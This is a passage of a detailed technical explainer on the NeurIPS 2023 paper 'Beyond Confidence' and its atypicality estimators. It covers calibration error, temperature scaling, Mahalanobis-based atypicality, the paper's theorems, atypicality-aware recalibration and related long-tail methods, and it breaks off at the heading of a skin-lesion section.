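# "Beyond Confidence": Carlos Guestrin and co-authors on atypical inputs and reliable uncertainty

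## What the paper proposes and how it measures atypicality

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, say a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. It usually also outputs a probability that the answer is right, and someone who downloads a pretrained classifier typically gets no other sign of how far to trust a prediction. In *Beyond Confidence*, Mert Yuksekgonul, Linjun Zhang, James Zou and Carlos Guestrin propose that such models should also come with an atypicality estimator, a small add-on that measures how poorly the training data cover an input. They reason that a low probability may mean either that the picture is ambiguous or that the training data contain almost nothing like it, and users can't tell which from the probability alone. Similarly, a high probability may be based on thousands of similar examples or on none.

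Yuksekgonul is the first author, and Zou and Guestrin were joint advisors. All three were at Stanford, and Zhang was at Rutgers. The work began as a talk at a workshop of ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, under a title that ended "Should Also Quantify Atypicality". In the abstract of that talk, Yuksekgonul and colleagues called for models "equipped not only with confidence but also with an atypicality estimator", but they mentioned only rare inputs. By the *Beyond Confidence* preprint in May 2023, they had added rare classes, language models and a study of skin lesions to the abstract. They then presented a workshop poster at a second conference, ICML, and the full paper at a third, NeurIPS 2023. Guestrin had worked on when to trust individual predictions before, as a co-author of LIME (2016), a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's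 behaviour near that input.

### Confidence and calibration

A neural network classifier first computes one raw score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The prediction's confidence is the largest of these, 0.84.

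Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often predictions are right. By the usual illustration, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, also use, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A model whose confidence runs higher than its accuracy is overconfident. The standard summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

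$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.95 and gets 54 right, and makes 40 at confidence 0.70 and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 0.90 in the first bin and 0.60 in the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Guo and colleagues used fifteen.

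Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5%. The remedy that worked best on their image tasks was temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the scores above become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. On the CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.3%.

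Choosing $T$ requires a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training, because a large network can fit nearly all of its training examples, which makes its confidence on them a poor guide. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe the usual procedure, which is to pick the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability given to the true class. This is easy because $T$ is a single number. Mattei and Loureiro also show that the method works equally well with a model's output probabilities when the raw scores are unavailable, which helps when recalibrating someone else's model.

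A model can have a low ECE and still be miscalibrated on some kinds of input. For example, a model that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 and gets 80 right has an ECE of zero. But if half of the inputs are familiar and half are unfamiliar, it might get 46 of 50 right on the familiar ones and 34 of 50 on the unfamiliar ones. It is then underconfident on the first half and overconfident on the second, and the errors cancel because ECE bins predictions only by confidence. No single temperature can fix both halves, because it adjusts predictions with the same scores in the same way. A measure of familiarity could separate the halves, and atypicality is one candidate.

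### Two definitions

The word comes from psychology, where a sparrow is a typical bird and a penguin an atypical one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

Here $P(x \mid y)$ is the probability density of $x$ among inputs of class $y$. The formula takes the negative logarithm of this density for the class that makes $x$ most likely, so a higher number means a more atypical input. It uses the logarithm because densities in many dimensions are extremely close to zero.

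Because the measure takes a maximum over classes, an input counts as atypical only if it is unusual for every class. A dog that looks like an ordinary wolf gets a low atypicality score because it is typical of the wolf class. The measure doesn't use the true label, so it cannot flag this kind of misclassification.

The second definition sets the atypicality of a class at $-\log P(y)$, where $P(y)$ is the class's share of the training data. With natural logarithms, a class that makes up a tenth of the data scores 2.3 and one that makes up a thousandth scores 6.9. The input measure would miss this rarity because it is based on densities within each class and doesn't account for how common the class is. For example, a textbook photograph of a very rare skin cancer can be a typical input even though its class is atypical.

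### Estimating atypicality from a trained network

Measuring class atypicality only requires dividing the number of training examples with a given label by the total. Input atypicality is harder to measure because the density of inputs such as photographs is unknown. The researchers estimate it from embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent inputs just before its final layer.

"Beyond Confidence" measures atypicality after the network has been trained. Guestrin and his co-authors run every training example through the network, keep its embedding, and average the embeddings of each class to get a class mean $\mu_c$. They then subtract from each embedding its class mean, pool these deviations, and compute from them one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. This gives each class a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with its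 own centre and a shape common to all the classes. For a new input, they compute the log-density of its embedding under each Gaussian, take the largest, and change the sign.

The classes share one covariance matrix because each class has far too few examples to fit its own matrix well. If embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, a covariance matrix has about 525,000 free entries. ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, has roughly 1,300 per class.

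Sharing the matrix also simplifies the formula. The log-density of a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, with $x$ now standing for the embedding, is

$$\log P(x \mid c) = -\tfrac12 (x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_c) \;-\; \tfrac12 \log|\Sigma| \;-\; \tfrac d2 \log 2\pi$$

Only the first term depends on the class. The other two are the same for all of them, so the largest log-density belongs to the class with the smallest first term, and

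$$a(x) = \tfrac12 \min_c\, (x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_c) + \text{constant}$$

The expression inside the minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, an ordinary squared distance rescaled so that differences count for more in directions where the data vary little. Input atypicality is therefore half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, plus a constant. If each class had its own covariance, the $\log|\Sigma|$ term would differ between classes, and atypicality would no longer depend on this distance alone.

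Gaussians describe the embeddings of some networks much better than others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, used the same distance to spot images from outside the training classes. It missed 31% of these images with a network that was 84.5% accurate on ImageNet, and 58% with one that was 87.1% accurate. In the second network, the lengths of the embeddings varied much more than they would under the fitted Gaussians, and length dominated the distance. Most of the image models in *Beyond Confidence* are ResNets, an older type, so this is not direct evidence against its results, but it is a reason to check the estimator on each new network before deploying it.

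The nearest-neighbour alternative avoids the Gaussian assumption by measuring how far an input lies from the closest training examples. The researchers report results with the average distance to the nearest five. This method takes more storage because it needs the embeddings of the training set, while a Gaussian estimator needs only a list of means and one matrix, which a developer could easily release alongside a model. For language models, which assign probabilities to text directly, the researchers use the negative log-likelihood of the prompt.

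### Four quadrants

Yuksekgonul and colleagues sort predictions into four quadrants by confidence and atypicality, and illustrate each with a picture. Predictions on typical inputs are labeled reliable when confidence is high (an ordinary golden retriever) and ambiguous when it is low (an image that is both a hog and a comic book). Predictions on atypical inputs are labeled extrapolation when confidence is high (a toy hog) and untrustworthy when it is low (an origami hog).

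A two-dimensional example shows how confidence and atypicality can differ. Two equally common classes have means (0,0) and (4,0) and the identity matrix as covariance, so Mahalanobis distance is the same as ordinary distance. The classifier computes the exact probability of each class.

| Point | Atypicality above the constant | Confidence | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.9997 | Reliable |
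| (2,0) | 2 | 0.5 | Ambiguous |
| (10,0) | 18 | almost exactly 1 | Extrapolation |
| (2,6) | 20 | 0.5 | Untrustworthy |

The point (10,0) is 6 away from the nearer mean, so half its squared distance is 18. The point (2,6) has a squared distance of 40 from both means, and half of that is 20. Confidence depends on the difference between the two squared distances, and atypicality depends on the smaller one. Moving right along the horizontal axis from (4,0) makes the second class ever more probable relative to the first, even as the point gets farther from both means. Only about one in 66 million members of the second class would lie as far from its mean as (10,0) does.

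The near-certainty at (10,0) is correct if the classes really are Gaussian that far out, but a training set would have no points there to check this. The toy case shows that confidence can be high where there are no data, but it doesn't establish that atypical inputs get overconfident predictions. Experiments are needed to show whether real classifiers go wrong in such places. The example also doesn't define where "typical" ends. In their experiments, the researchers mostly rank inputs by atypicality and compare groups of equal size, without a fixed cut-off.

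### Two neighbouring ideas

The paper's atypicality estimator is nearly the same as one already used for out-of-distribution detection. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Kimin Lee and colleagues, scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean. In the simplified form that Müller and Hein describe, which uses only the embeddings just before the final layer, that score ranks inputs exactly as Gaussian atypicality does. The difference is in how the score is used. A detector rejects any input beyond a threshold, which evaluators typically set so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, and the 5% that fail count as false alarms. Yuksekgonul and colleagues focus on those inputs, which are rare but do belong to the training distribution. They want a usable probability for each one, and they get it by letting the correction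 to confidence vary with atypicality.

Atypicality is also related to the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and would shrink with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from real ambiguity in the input and would not. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), by Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues, measures epistemic uncertainty by the density of an input's embedding and aleatoric uncertainty from the softmax probabilities. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their Gaussian approach from that work, but used one shared covariance instead of one per class. Still, atypicality is not the same as epistemic uncertainty. Someone who knew for certain that the toy classes were Gaussian would have no epistemic uncertainty at (10,0), but the point's atypicality would still be 18. Atypicality describes where an input lies relative to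 the data, and it is evidence of ignorance only to the extent that the model's rule is unreliable away from the data. Class atypicality is just a frequency and doesn't obviously fit either kind of uncertainty.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that their atypicality scores depend on the network as well as the training data, because they estimate density from the network's embeddings. Two networks trained on the same pictures can therefore give different results about which ones are rare. A network that fits the data badly may also produce poor estimates, which they warn can make performance worse. If a network maps a bizarre image to nearly the same embedding as a common one, a density estimate fitted afterwards cannot recover the difference. *probly* (2026), a description of software for uncertainty methods, explains that Mukhoti and colleagues guard against this by constraining the network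 during training so that the embeddings roughly preserve distances between inputs. An estimator added to a finished model lacks this protection. Müller and Hein found that detectors of this type often miss plain black or single-colour images, because the embeddings of such images tend to be short and can land close to a class mean.

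## Whether rare inputs get overconfident predictions

To test this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took trained classifiers, sorted each one's test inputs by atypicality into five groups of equal size, and computed the ECE of each group. Most of the classifiers sort images. One, RoBERTa, sorts text: it gets pairs of sentences from a collection called MNLI and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. These are the errors before any correction, averaged over ten random splits of the test data:

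| Classifier and data | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most atypical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.061 | 0.065 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.142 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.257 | 0.371 |

The most atypical fifth has the largest error in every row, but the rise can be abrupt. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, nearly all the miscalibration is in that last fifth. The result doesn't seem to depend on the Gaussian assumption, because the nearest-neighbour measure gives a similar one. With that measure, ResNet50's error is 0.029 in each of the first three fifths, 0.046 in the fourth and 0.076 in the last.

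These numbers don't yet show that atypicality is useful to someone who already knows the prediction's confidence. Suppose a network is well calibrated at confidence 0.99 and ten points too confident at 0.7, regardless of the input. If typical pictures mostly get 0.99 and atypical ones mostly get 0.7, the ECE will rise with atypicality, even though the confidence alone is enough to judge how far to trust the prediction. To find out whether atypicality adds anything, we need to compare inputs that get the same confidence.

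### Holding confidence fixed

*Beyond Confidence* makes this comparison in a grid for ResNet18. Each cell holds the average confidence minus the accuracy.

| Confidence | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most atypical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94–1.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.66–0.94 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 0.41–0.66 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
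| 0.22–0.41 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.02–0.22 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The gap grows from left to right in every row, apart from a plateau in the lowest one. In the 0.66–0.94 band, it rises from 0.04 to 0.35. If the average confidence in that band's last cell is around 0.8, the network is right less than half the time there.

However, the test images for this grid combine ordinary ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-R, a set of images of toys, origami and other unusual renderings of ImageNet classes. The network never trained on these renderings, and they probably fall mostly in the atypical columns. The grid therefore mixes rarity within the training distribution, which is the paper's main subject, with a change of distribution. This mixture greatly affects the size of the effect. On ImageNet alone, the same ResNet18 has an ECE of 0.054 on the most atypical fifth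 of images, while every cell in the grid's last column is at least 0.09.

The paper's later experiments with prediction sets can be used to check for overconfidence on ImageNet alone, at least at high confidence. A prediction set is a list of candidate labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. For very confident predictions, the list has one label, so the share of lists that contain the true label is the accuracy. The researchers divided ResNet152's predictions into six groups by confidence (after temperature scaling) and six by atypicality. In the second-highest confidence group, where confidence was about 0.98 or higher, accuracy fell from 98.8% for the most typical inputs to 97.0% for the most atypical. In the highest confidence group, it fell from 99.2% to 99.1%.

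A fall of under two points is far smaller than the 12-point widening in the top row of the grid, though it still means two and a half times as many errors. On ordinary photographs, the most confident predictions are about equally reliable whether the input is typical or not. This fits poorly with the extrapolation quadrant, where atypicality was supposed to reveal high confidence unsupported by data.

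### Rare classes

To study class atypicality, the researchers used long-tailed datasets, whose training data contain many examples of a few classes and few examples of the rest. On ImageNet-LT, the long-tailed version of ImageNet, a ResNeXt50 network classified 71.6% of images correctly in the most common fifth of classes and 11.3% in the rarest fifth. ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.324 between the same two groups. On Places365-LT, which contains scenes, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 8.1%.

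These are big differences, but the grouping uses each picture's true class, which a deployed model doesn't have. Grouping this way can also make a calibrated model look badly overconfident on rare classes. Suppose a model assigns 100 pictures to a common class at confidence 0.9, and 90 of them belong there while 10 show a rare class. The model is calibrated on these 100 pictures, but when they are grouped by true class, the 10 rare ones have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of zero, while the other 90 look slightly underconfident.

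That can't be the full explanation on ImageNet-LT. If it were, underconfidence on common classes would balance the overconfidence on rare ones, but the ECE of 0.019 in the most common fifth is too small for that. The test set also contributes because it has the same number of pictures from every class. Rare classes therefore appear much more often than they did in training, and a network that learned to favour common classes makes more mistakes.

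On CIFAR10-LT, calibration error does not always rise with atypicality, although *Beyond Confidence* describes the relationship as monotonic. From the most common fifth of classes to the rarest, the ECE is 0.017, 0.054, 0.152, 0.098 and 0.244, and accuracy recovers from 67.2% to 77.9% between the third and fourth groups. Each fifth contains only two classes, so the difficulty of those particular classes may well matter as much as their rarity.

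### What the theorem proves

The paper also proves a result, Theorem 3.1, for a much simpler classifier, logistic regression. Inputs $X$ come from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. The label is 1 with probability $\sigma(\beta^* \cdot X)$ and −1 otherwise, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score into a probability. Logistic regression has exactly the right form for such data, and it estimates the coefficients $\beta^*$ from $n$ examples. Atypicality in this setting is $\|X\|^2/2$, so atypical inputs are those far from the origin.

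The theorem assumes that the true coefficients are small, that the ratio $\kappa = d/n$ is small, and that $n$ is large. Under these assumptions, if the inputs are sorted into equal groups from least to most atypical, the average overconfidence in each group is never negative and increases from each group to the next.

The proof starts with the calibration error at a given confidence $u$. With limited data, the fitted coefficients $\hat\beta$ differ from the true ones in length and direction, and the scores come out too extreme. Using earlier work by Yu Bai and colleagues, the researchers write the error as

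$$u - P(Y=1 \mid \text{confidence} = u) \;\approx\; \kappa\,\bigl[c_1\, z\,\sigma'(z) - c_2\, \sigma''(z)\bigr], \qquad z = \sigma^{-1}(u)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants and $z$ is the score behind the confidence. The bracket grows with $z$ as $z$ goes from 0 to 1, which corresponds to confidence between 0.5 and 0.73.

The length and direction of a Gaussian vector are independent, and the score $\hat\beta \cdot X$ equals the length of $X$ times a factor that depends only on its direction. Atypical inputs, which are those farther from the origin, therefore tend to get more extreme scores. More extreme scores mean higher confidence, which means a larger error by the formula above.

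The right-hand side has no term for atypicality, so in this proof two inputs with the same confidence get the same calibration error, however atypical they are. The theorem can explain a rise in average overconfidence from one atypicality group to the next. It doesn't establish the pattern in the grid, where atypical inputs do worse *at the same confidence*, which is the reason to report atypicality.

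The argument also needs most scores to stay small, because the bracket peaks at a confidence of about 0.8 and then shrinks towards zero. Small coefficients keep the scores small for most inputs, but Gaussian inputs can produce scores of any size, and the proof doesn't deal separately with the large ones. The predicted effect can be tiny too. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all Gaussian inputs have almost the same length, and the most atypical fifth are on average only about 6% longer than the least atypical fifth.

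### The same comparison on 504 models

Better evidence for the fixed-confidence pattern comes from a concurrent study. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, examined 504 pretrained ImageNet models from a public library. Their measure, proximity, is

$$D(x) = \exp\bigl(-\text{average distance from } x \text{ to its 10 nearest neighbours}\bigr)$$

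They measure distance between embeddings and look for neighbours among held-out validation images, not training images. Low proximity corresponds to high atypicality. They call a difference in accuracy between low- and high-proximity inputs with the same confidence "proximity bias".

For each model, Xiong and colleagues took the 20% of images with the highest proximity and the 20% with the lowest. They paired images across the two groups by confidence, discarded pairs that differed by more than 0.05, and compared the groups' accuracy. More than 80% of the models showed a statistically significant difference, and 72% still did after a correction for multiple tests. All the models were tested on the same ImageNet images, so this is strong evidence across architectures but not across kinds of data.

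More accurate models tended to have a larger bias. Among these, transformers, a newer family of networks, had a larger bias than convolutional networks such as ResNets. This matters for *Beyond Confidence*, whose image results all come from convolutional networks. Temperature scaling barely changed the bias, as expected, because it treats all inputs with the same score the same way.

Xiong and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the overconfidence. In one of their examples, accuracy on training images exceeded accuracy on validation images by 31.67 points at low proximity and by 0.6 points at high proximity. They also found that confidence falls in sparse regions, but more slowly than accuracy does. In Theorem 3.1 of "Beyond Confidence", however, confidence rises with atypicality, so the mechanism in that proof probably doesn't explain why real networks are overconfident on rare inputs.

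Their remedy, ProCal, uses a prediction's confidence and proximity to re-estimate the chance that it is correct. One version estimates how correct and incorrect predictions are distributed over these two numbers and applies Bayes' rule. The other sorts predictions into a two-dimensional grid and corrects each confidence by half its cell's average error. On iNaturalist 2021, a long-tailed set of wildlife photographs, ProCal cut a ResNet50's ECE from 4.85% to 0.78%, or from 2.03% to 0.70% when applied after temperature scaling. The gain was much smaller over the best existing method, multi-isotonic regression. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, adding ProCal to that method lowered ECE from 1.03% to 0.95%, which was not a significant difference.

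To score such methods, Xiong and colleagues introduced PIECE, a version of ECE that bins predictions by proximity as well as confidence, so that overconfidence in one proximity group can't cancel out underconfidence in another. They prove that PIECE is never smaller than ECE. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that this would hold for any added binning variable, so a PIECE above the ECE is weak evidence that proximity in particular matters. It also notes that reducing proximity bias doesn't guarantee better calibration, and reports that a method that ignores proximity achieved much lower ECE than ProCal. This criticism doesn't apply to the matched-pairs test, because that test compares accuracy directly.

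Later theoretical work addresses the fixed-confidence question more directly. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) compares two groups of inputs with similar scores but different proximity, and splits the total error into random fluctuation, calibration error and distribution shift. The paper uses this split to derive an upper bound on proximity bias for models whose scores match class frequencies in each neighbourhood of inputs. It does not show that ordinary networks must be overconfident on rare inputs.

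### Newer vision models

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three image networks newer than ResNets, are underconfident on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a test set with somewhat different images, the ECE of older networks was 0.016 to 0.051 higher than on ImageNet, while that of the newer ones was 0.022 to 0.037 lower. The change of test set generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, which brought the newer networks closer to calibration because they had been underconfident on ImageNet.

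Hekler and colleagues didn't group inputs by atypicality. If rare inputs behave like mildly shifted ones, they could be the best calibrated inputs of such a network, and the pattern in this section's first table would be reversed. Atypical inputs could still be less accurate than typical ones at the same confidence. That relative claim seems considerably safer than the absolute claim that rare inputs get overconfident predictions.

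A similar split appears in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that after developers tune CLIP's prompts on a set of classes, the model is underconfident on those classes and overconfident on new ones. The new classes were absent from the tuning data, though, not just rare in it.

Current models are still less accurate on unusual inputs. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models recognise an object in usual and unusual pairings, such as a skateboard with a person and a skateboard with a cat. Five families of models, including the recent DINOv3, performed 5 to 11 points worse on the unusual pairings. More pretraining data didn't narrow the gap, and larger models narrowed it but didn't close it. The study didn't measure calibration, so it's still unclear whether the models'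 confidence drops as much as their accuracy.

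## Correcting classifiers with atypicality

Temperature scaling can improve calibration for some inputs and worsen it for others. *Beyond Confidence* reports that, for ResNet18 on ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the most atypical fifth of images from 0.054 to 0.033. The most typical fifth needed little correction, and its ECE nearly doubled, from 0.017 to 0.031. When the researchers fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group, the more atypical groups needed higher temperatures on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

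### The formula

Atypicality-aware recalibration, or AAR, makes the temperature a smooth function of atypicality and adds a score for each class:

$$\log P_{\text{AAR}}(y \mid x) = \phi(a(x)) \, \log P(y \mid x) + S_y - \log Z(x), \qquad \phi(a) = c_2 a^2 + c_1 a + c_0$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the model's own probability for class $y$, and $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. The multiplier $\phi$ is the inverse of a temperature, so $\phi = 0.5$ has the same effect as $T = 2$. The class score $S_y$ is the same for every input. With $K$ classes there are $K + 3$ numbers to fit, or 1,003 for ImageNet. As in temperature scaling, the researchers choose them to minimise cross-entropy on the calibration set. Fitting takes under a minute on an ordinary processor once the network's outputs are available.

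Suppose a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the class scores are 0 and 1.5. At $\phi = 1$, AAR multiplies the second probability by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, which gives 0.9 and 0.448. These normalise to about 0.67 and 0.33. At $\phi = 0.5$, AAR first takes square roots, which gives 0.949 and 0.316. Multiplying the second by 4.48 gives 1.417, and the final probabilities are about 0.40 and 0.60. The predicted class has changed, which can never happen with temperature scaling. In this example, it changes whenever $\phi$ is below 0.68.

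The formula does not require $\phi$ to be positive. A quadratic fitted to ordinary inputs could become negative for an input far more atypical than any in the calibration set, and the correction would then use the model's ranking of the classes in reverse.

The paper introduces AAR in a slightly different form, as a weighted geometric average of the model's probabilities and a fixed distribution over classes:

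$$P(y \mid x) ^{\psi(a(x))} \, \bigl(e^{S_y}\bigr)^{1-\psi(a(x))} \big/ Z(x)$$

The idea comes from research on pooling expert opinions, in which better experts get more weight. For a typical input, $\psi$ is close to 1 and the model's prediction gets most of the weight. The researchers write that this weighted average "simplifies" to the fitted form, but the two aren't equivalent. The logarithm of the average is $\psi \log P(y \mid x) + (1-\psi) S_y$, up to normalisation. Dividing by $1-\psi$ gives the fitted form with $\phi = \psi/(1-\psi)$. As long as $\psi$ is below 1, this division keeps the ranking of the classes, but it changes their probabilities in the same way as a change of temperature. In the example above, $\psi = 0.5$ corresponds to $\phi = 1$, and the average gives 0.59 and 0.41 instead of the fitted form's 0.67 and 0.33.

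The difference also means that the class scores contribute little for typical inputs in the weighted average, but apply in full to every input in the fitted form.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem G.2, in the paper's appendix, concerns an idealised version of AAR with two classes and no class scores. The temperature can be any function of atypicality and is chosen to minimise expected cross-entropy over the whole population rather than a finite calibration set. According to the theorem, this version's average squared calibration error at every level of atypicality is no larger than that of the original model or the model after ordinary temperature scaling.

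The proof splits the mean squared error at a given atypicality into calibration error and a remainder. Changing the temperature at that atypicality doesn't change the order of the predictions, so the remainder stays the same, and the temperature with the lowest squared error also has the lowest calibration error. The options include leaving the model unchanged and using the single global temperature, so the best option's calibration error can't be higher than that of either.

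The next step of the proof assumes that the same temperature minimises both cross-entropy and squared error, but the two temperatures generally differ. The derivative in the proof leaves out a factor of the score. The guarantee holds if calibration error means excess cross-entropy instead of squared error, because cross-entropy splits in the same way.

The argument shows that a varying temperature is at least as good as a fixed one when there is unlimited data to fit it. This would hold if the temperature varied with any other property of the input, even a picture's file size, so only experiments can show whether atypicality is a good choice.

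### Results on balanced data

The main competing method in these experiments is AdaTS, which predicts a temperature for each input. Joy, Pinto and colleagues introduced it in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022). AdaTS trains a variational autoencoder to compress the classifier's embeddings into a simpler space, with one Gaussian per class. A second small network turns the log-likelihoods under these Gaussians into a temperature. The version that Yuksekgonul and his co-authors ran has millions of parameters.

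These are the errors on the most atypical fifth of inputs:

| Classifier and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | AdaTS | AAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR-10 | 0.142 | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
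| WideResNet28, CIFAR-100 | 0.371 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.109 |

AAR does better than AdaTS on ImageNet and about as well elsewhere. For ResNet18, it also avoids the harm temperature scaling did to calibration on typical images, with an ECE between 0.015 and 0.019 in all five groups. These are good results for such a simple method. However, AdaTS relies on a similar idea, since its temperature also depends on how likely an embedding is under class Gaussians. Joy and colleagues chose this design after seeing that the CIFAR-10 images that contributed most to calibration error tended to lie far from the centre of their class. The comparison therefore suggests that a quadratic can replace a neural network, but it is weaker evidence about whether likelihood is the right input.

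The ImageNet gains also depend on the Gaussian estimator. Nearest-neighbour distance identifies poorly calibrated inputs too, but when the researchers used it to measure atypicality, AAR's ECE on the most atypical fifth was 0.038 for ResNet50, against 0.039 for temperature scaling. The differences for the other two ResNets were just as small, and on CIFAR-100 AAR did worse than temperature scaling, at 0.117 against 0.086.

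### Long-tailed data and the class scores

AAR's largest gains are on long-tailed datasets. On ImageNet-LT, it raised the overall accuracy of a ResNeXt50 from 0.44 to 0.50. The gain came from rare classes, at some cost to common ones:

| Fifth of classes | Accuracy before | Accuracy with AAR | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with AAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 0.716 | 0.627 | 0.073 | 0.013 |
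| Second | 0.592 | 0.576 | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.481 | 0.525 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Fourth | 0.309 | 0.446 | 0.079 | 0.032 |
| Rarest | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0.230 | 0.082 |

Accuracy also rose from 0.30 to 0.38 on Places365-LT and from 0.45 to 0.50 on CIFAR100-LT. Temperature scaling and AdaTS cannot change accuracy.

It is doubtful that input atypicality has much to do with these accuracy gains. The training data were long-tailed, but the calibration and test sets contain equally many images of each class. This mismatch has a standard correction that uses only class frequencies. By Bayes' rule, a model's probability for a class is proportional to how well the input fits the class times how common the class was in training. If all classes are equally common at test time, the second factor has to come out:

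$$\log P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = \log P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{train}}(y) + \text{constant}$$

This is the AAR formula with $\phi = 1$ and $S_y = -\log P_{\text{train}}(y)$, which is the class atypicality. ImageNet-LT has between 5 and 1,280 training images per class, so the rarest class should get a score about 5.5 higher than the most common one. AAR doesn't use the training frequencies, but its fitted scores rise with class atypicality. Hong, Han and colleagues (2020) tested the frequency correction by itself in *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* and found that it matched or beat the best long-tail methods of the time.

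Other class-only methods have produced almost the same gains as AAR. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) kept a trained network's embeddings fixed and rebalanced only its final layer, either by retraining it on equal numbers of examples from each class or by rescaling each class's weights. This raised a ResNeXt-50's accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 44.4% to between 49.4% and 49.9%, and a ResNet-152's accuracy on the long-tailed Places data from 30.2% to between 36.7% and 37.9%. Small differences from AAR's results mean little because the networks were trained separately, but none of these methods used input atypicality.

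Two ImageNet-LT results in *Beyond Confidence* are what we'd expect if AAR's gains came from the class scores rather than from atypicality. When the network had been trained on a more balanced mix of classes, AAR raised accuracy only from 0.47 to 0.48. Replacing Gaussian atypicality with nearest-neighbour distance changed the accuracy in each fifth of the classes by at most 0.001, although this might also be because the two measures agree closely on this dataset. The choice of measure mattered more on Places365-LT, where accuracy in the rarest fifth of classes was 0.283 with one and 0.207 with the other.

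The direct test would be to fit the class scores with $\phi$ held constant, so that atypicality plays no part. The paper doesn't report this test, either here or for balanced data, where the class scores might also explain some of AAR's advantage because temperature scaling and AdaTS don't have them. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset and doesn't use atypicality, yet it raised accuracy on image tasks by an average of 0.62 percentage points in *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods.

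Whether the accuracy gain is useful depends on the inputs the model will receive. Hong and colleagues object that balanced test sets are often unrealistic, because deployment inputs may be long-tailed too. Suppose 60% of inputs came from the most common fifth of classes, and 20%, 10%, 7% and 3% from each of the other fifths in turn. With the accuracies in the table, AAR would lower overall accuracy from 62% to 58%. A developer could avoid this by fitting AAR on a calibration set with the same mix of classes as in deployment.

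### The skin-lesion study

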